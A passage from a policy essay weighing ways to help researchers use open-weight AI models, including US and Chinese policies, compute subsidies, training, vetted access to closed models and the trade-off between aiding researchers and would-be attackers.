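The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by the Republican congressman Gabe Evans, would do less. According to his office's summary, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the Department of Commerce would identify what keeps people from adopting American open models, assess the risks of models from hostile countries and publish comparisons. Researchers could use those comparisons, but the summary mentions no money for building models. The bill passed a House subcommittee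 on 1 September and doesn't seem to have had a vote since. It will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

China's government has promoted openness more directly. The State Council's 2025 policy for its "AI Plus" programme lists science first among the areas where it wants people to use AI. It calls for open-source projects with international influence and encourages universities to count contributions to them towards students' credits and lecturers' records. The House chairmen regard this policy as part of a strategy to make other countries dependent, and report that state funds help Chinese developers bear heavy losses. Researchers in other countries can benefit from the free models even if the chairmen are right about the motive.

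Researchers already have good free models, so funding a national one would help only if a lack of suitable weights were holding them back. Supporters can reply that the supply of new models may not last. Alibaba already keeps its newest large model closed, and the House chairmen say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If the supply ended, existing copies would keep working, but researchers would have no successors to move to.

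A second reply, stronger for research, is that most free models come without their training data, and studies like the ones using Olmo are impossible without it. A new American model with public weights and secret data would not make such studies possible. The open letter's call for public investment in shared datasets, tools and ways of testing models comes closest to addressing this problem. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed about $152 million to Ai2 for fully open models for science, which researchers couldn't already download from Alibaba.

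### Paying for computing power

Subsidised computing helps if people have suitable weights and know how to use them but lack machines. The signatories of the open letter request it for startups and researchers, and Fleming and colleagues request it for particle theorists. The main American bill, the CREATE AI Act, would make permanent a national service that shares computing, data and models with researchers. A House committee considered it in June 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025).

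What a subsidy achieves depends greatly on the form it takes. At the prices used earlier, $1 million would pay for any one of the following:

- about 1,000 runs of continued pretraining for a model with 8 billion weights, at 10 billion tokens each;
- a private copy of Kimi K3 for about 26 months;
- 227 billion output tokens from GLM-5.2 through a hosting company, not counting input.

If the tokens were divided among 10,000 groups, each would get 22.7 million, enough to sort about 22 sets of 10,000 interview answers. Hosted access therefore reaches far more people per dollar than processors do. However, it is also the most limited option, and the housing group can't use it because its letters are not allowed to leave the university. A public service like NDIF falls between hosted access and processors.

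Free computing tends to go to people who already have plenty, as Allen and Taufer found for national resources in the United States. An agency could reserve part of the budget for institutions that have never applied and pay for staff to help them start. It should then count completed projects rather than processor hours, which accumulate even when a job fails.

### Training people

The American policy documents offer little to researchers who lack skills. The open letter asks for computing power, shared resources and freedom from early restrictions, but not for training. Evans's office doesn't mention training either, and none of the five headings in the House chairmen's recommendations concerns it. This may be because many of the signatories sell computing or software, while no group has an obvious interest in lobbying for a training programme, which takes years to show results. The State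 Council's encouragement to universities to give credit for work on open-source projects is a small exception, since students learn by doing that work.

Ding's theory and the Wiley survey both support broad training. But agents are taking over many of the skills that a course would teach, which is a good reason not to spend a term on installing inference engines. It is a much weaker reason to leave out research judgement, which is more important because agents produce results so quickly.

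Courses can't teach everything, and the laser study suggests that contact with an experienced person helps. Suppose a university system employs an engineer for a total of $150,000 a year, and the engineer spends two weeks with each of 22 research groups. That is about $6,800 per group, so $1 million would reach 146 groups. Spending the same $1 million on hosted tokens for 10,000 groups would do as much good if 1.5% of those groups used them to produce sound research they could not otherwise have done. Nobody knows whether the actual figure is above or below 1.5%. An agency could find out by assigning some applicants tokens, some an engineer and some both, and asking independent reviewers to judge the results.

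### Deeper access to closed models

Some researchers have the skill and money to study the most advanced models but still can't, because nobody outside the companies has the weights. Developers could offer them more than a subscription without publishing the weights. They could guarantee that an exact version will stay available for several years, return the probabilities behind each answer, or run researchers' experiments in-house and send back the model's intermediate values. The first two would remove much of Michaelov and colleagues' objection to closed models, and the third would allow work that now requires the weights.

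Few developers offer any of this. OpenAI's academic programme gives researchers more use of its ordinary products, which suits people who use models as instruments. Developers have a reason to hesitate, because large numbers of probabilities or intermediate values can help a competitor imitate a model. Limits on volume would reduce that risk but would also rule out some experiments.

Researchers would still depend on the company. It could reject a critic's application, or it might have to end access for reasons outside its control, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. An independent body could choose the researchers, and a contract could fix a minimum period of access. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent by requiring the largest online platforms to share data with researchers whom national regulators have vetted. But a contract would not override a government order, so projects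 that must be repeatable in ten years should use a model that the researchers can store.

### Lower barriers also help attackers

Many research groups lack the money or skill to use open-weight models, and the same shortages slow people who want to cause harm. Easier fine-tuning tools help both sociologists and fraudsters, so a government that lowers these barriers has to consider how much each group gains.

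To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose there are 10,000 research groups and 100 would-be attackers, and 10% of each have enough skill to use a certain model. A free online course raises the share to 30% in both populations, adding 2,000 capable groups and 20 capable attackers. To keep the expected number of successful attacks unchanged, defenders would have to cut each capable attacker's chance of success by two-thirds. In general, if the share of attackers with the skill rises from *a* to *b*, defenders must reduce that chance by a fraction 1 − *a*/*b*.

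Suppose that universities teach the course only to enrolled researchers and concentrate on research design. The share of capable groups still rises to 30%, but the share of capable attackers rises only to 12%, so defenders need a reduction of just 17%. The real figures are unknown, and counting capable groups and attackers does not measure the severity of an attack, which matters because one successful biological attack could outweigh the benefits of any number of good papers.

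Training can help researchers more than attackers, because much of what researchers lack is of little use to an attacker. Knowing how to write a codebook for housing complaints, for example, doesn't help anyone break into a bank's computer systems. An attacker also finds out immediately when a break-in fails, whereas a sociologist with wrong labels gets no such feedback and so needs more training in judgement. General skills, such as running and fine-tuning models, are harder to confine to researchers. Teachers in sensitive fields can restrict specific methods to supervised students, as laboratories already do with dangerous organisms.

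Vetted access separates people by identity. It works for closed models and hosted services, where a company can check users' identities and cut off those who break the rules, as in the programme to which OpenAI admitted Hugging Face. The advantage lasts only until an open-weight model reaches the same ability. Vetting also tends to exclude independent scholars and small colleges, who are unfamiliar to the people checking them. The June order against foreign nationals was an extreme example that shut out far more honest researchers than attackers.

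Defensive work doesn't require anyone to sort good users from bad. Repairing a flaw protects against both skilled attackers and beginners, and places no burden on researchers. The signatories of the open letter argue that open models themselves favour defence, because more people can find and fix weaknesses. Amodei doubts that this is generally true and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Both positions fit some of the evidence. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM-5.2, and the attacker in South Korea used DeepSeek. In software, defenders can often repair a flaw once and distribute the repair to everyone, so wide access may favour them if people install repairs promptly. No comparable repair exists for a new biological virus, so Amodei's caution seems justified there.

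Keeping skills scarce is becoming a weaker protection against misuse, because attackers who lack them can use an open-weight agent that no company monitors. A government that declined to train researchers would lose their research, and the safety it gained in return would shrink each year. The case for withholding help remains strongest for a few hands-on biological methods, which agents can't yet carry out by themselves and most research groups don't need.

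### How the ranking changes with the scarce input

The order in which these options deserve money depends on what a group lacks.

| Scarce input | Most useful options | Options that add little | Effect of restricting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Free release, fully open models, deeper access to closed models | More processors | Large loss for research |
| Hardware | Hosted access for prompting, computing grants for training and internals | Another very large open model | Loss mainly for groups that use small models or hosts |
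| Skill | Training, visiting engineers, shared technical staff | More processors, another open model | Small loss at first, then fewer people who learn by practising |

A single university may need all three kinds of support. Its sociologists may lack technical skills, its computational linguists may lack processors for continued pretraining, and its AI safety group may want to study the internals of a model that only Anthropic or OpenAI can run. A funding agency will spend its money better if it asks applicants what stopped their last project than if it offers everyone the same kind of support.

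Countries with few suitable models, processors and trained people benefit less from any single programme. In a hypothetical country with 1,000 research groups, 50 have adequate hardware, 80 have adequate skill and 40 have both. Free weights would help the 40 groups that have both. Also giving every group hardware would raise that number to 80, while giving every group training instead would raise it to only 50. In each case, more than 90% of the groups would still be unable to use the models.

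Hosted open-weight models are the cheapest solution, because they replace the hardware and remove part of the technical work. If each of the 1,000 groups used 10 million output tokens a year from GLM-5.2, the output would cost $44,000 in total. Renting one server with eight processors for a year would cost about $210,000. The country could spend the difference on a few engineers who choose hosts, prepare ready-made applications and visit departments, much as the staff of the CUNY AI Lab do. Neighbouring countries could share a server for fine-tuning and for records that may not go abroad. Students could also practise on it.

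If a model handles Amharic badly, buying more tokens won't solve that problem for a group that studies Amharic texts. A shared dataset in the country's languages may be more useful. Local researchers are best placed to build it, and developers in other countries could then use it to improve their models.

Such a country also has no influence over what the United States forbids or China stops publishing. It can protect itself cheaply by storing models while their licences allow it. Even Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a national library could keep a copy years before any local university can run it.
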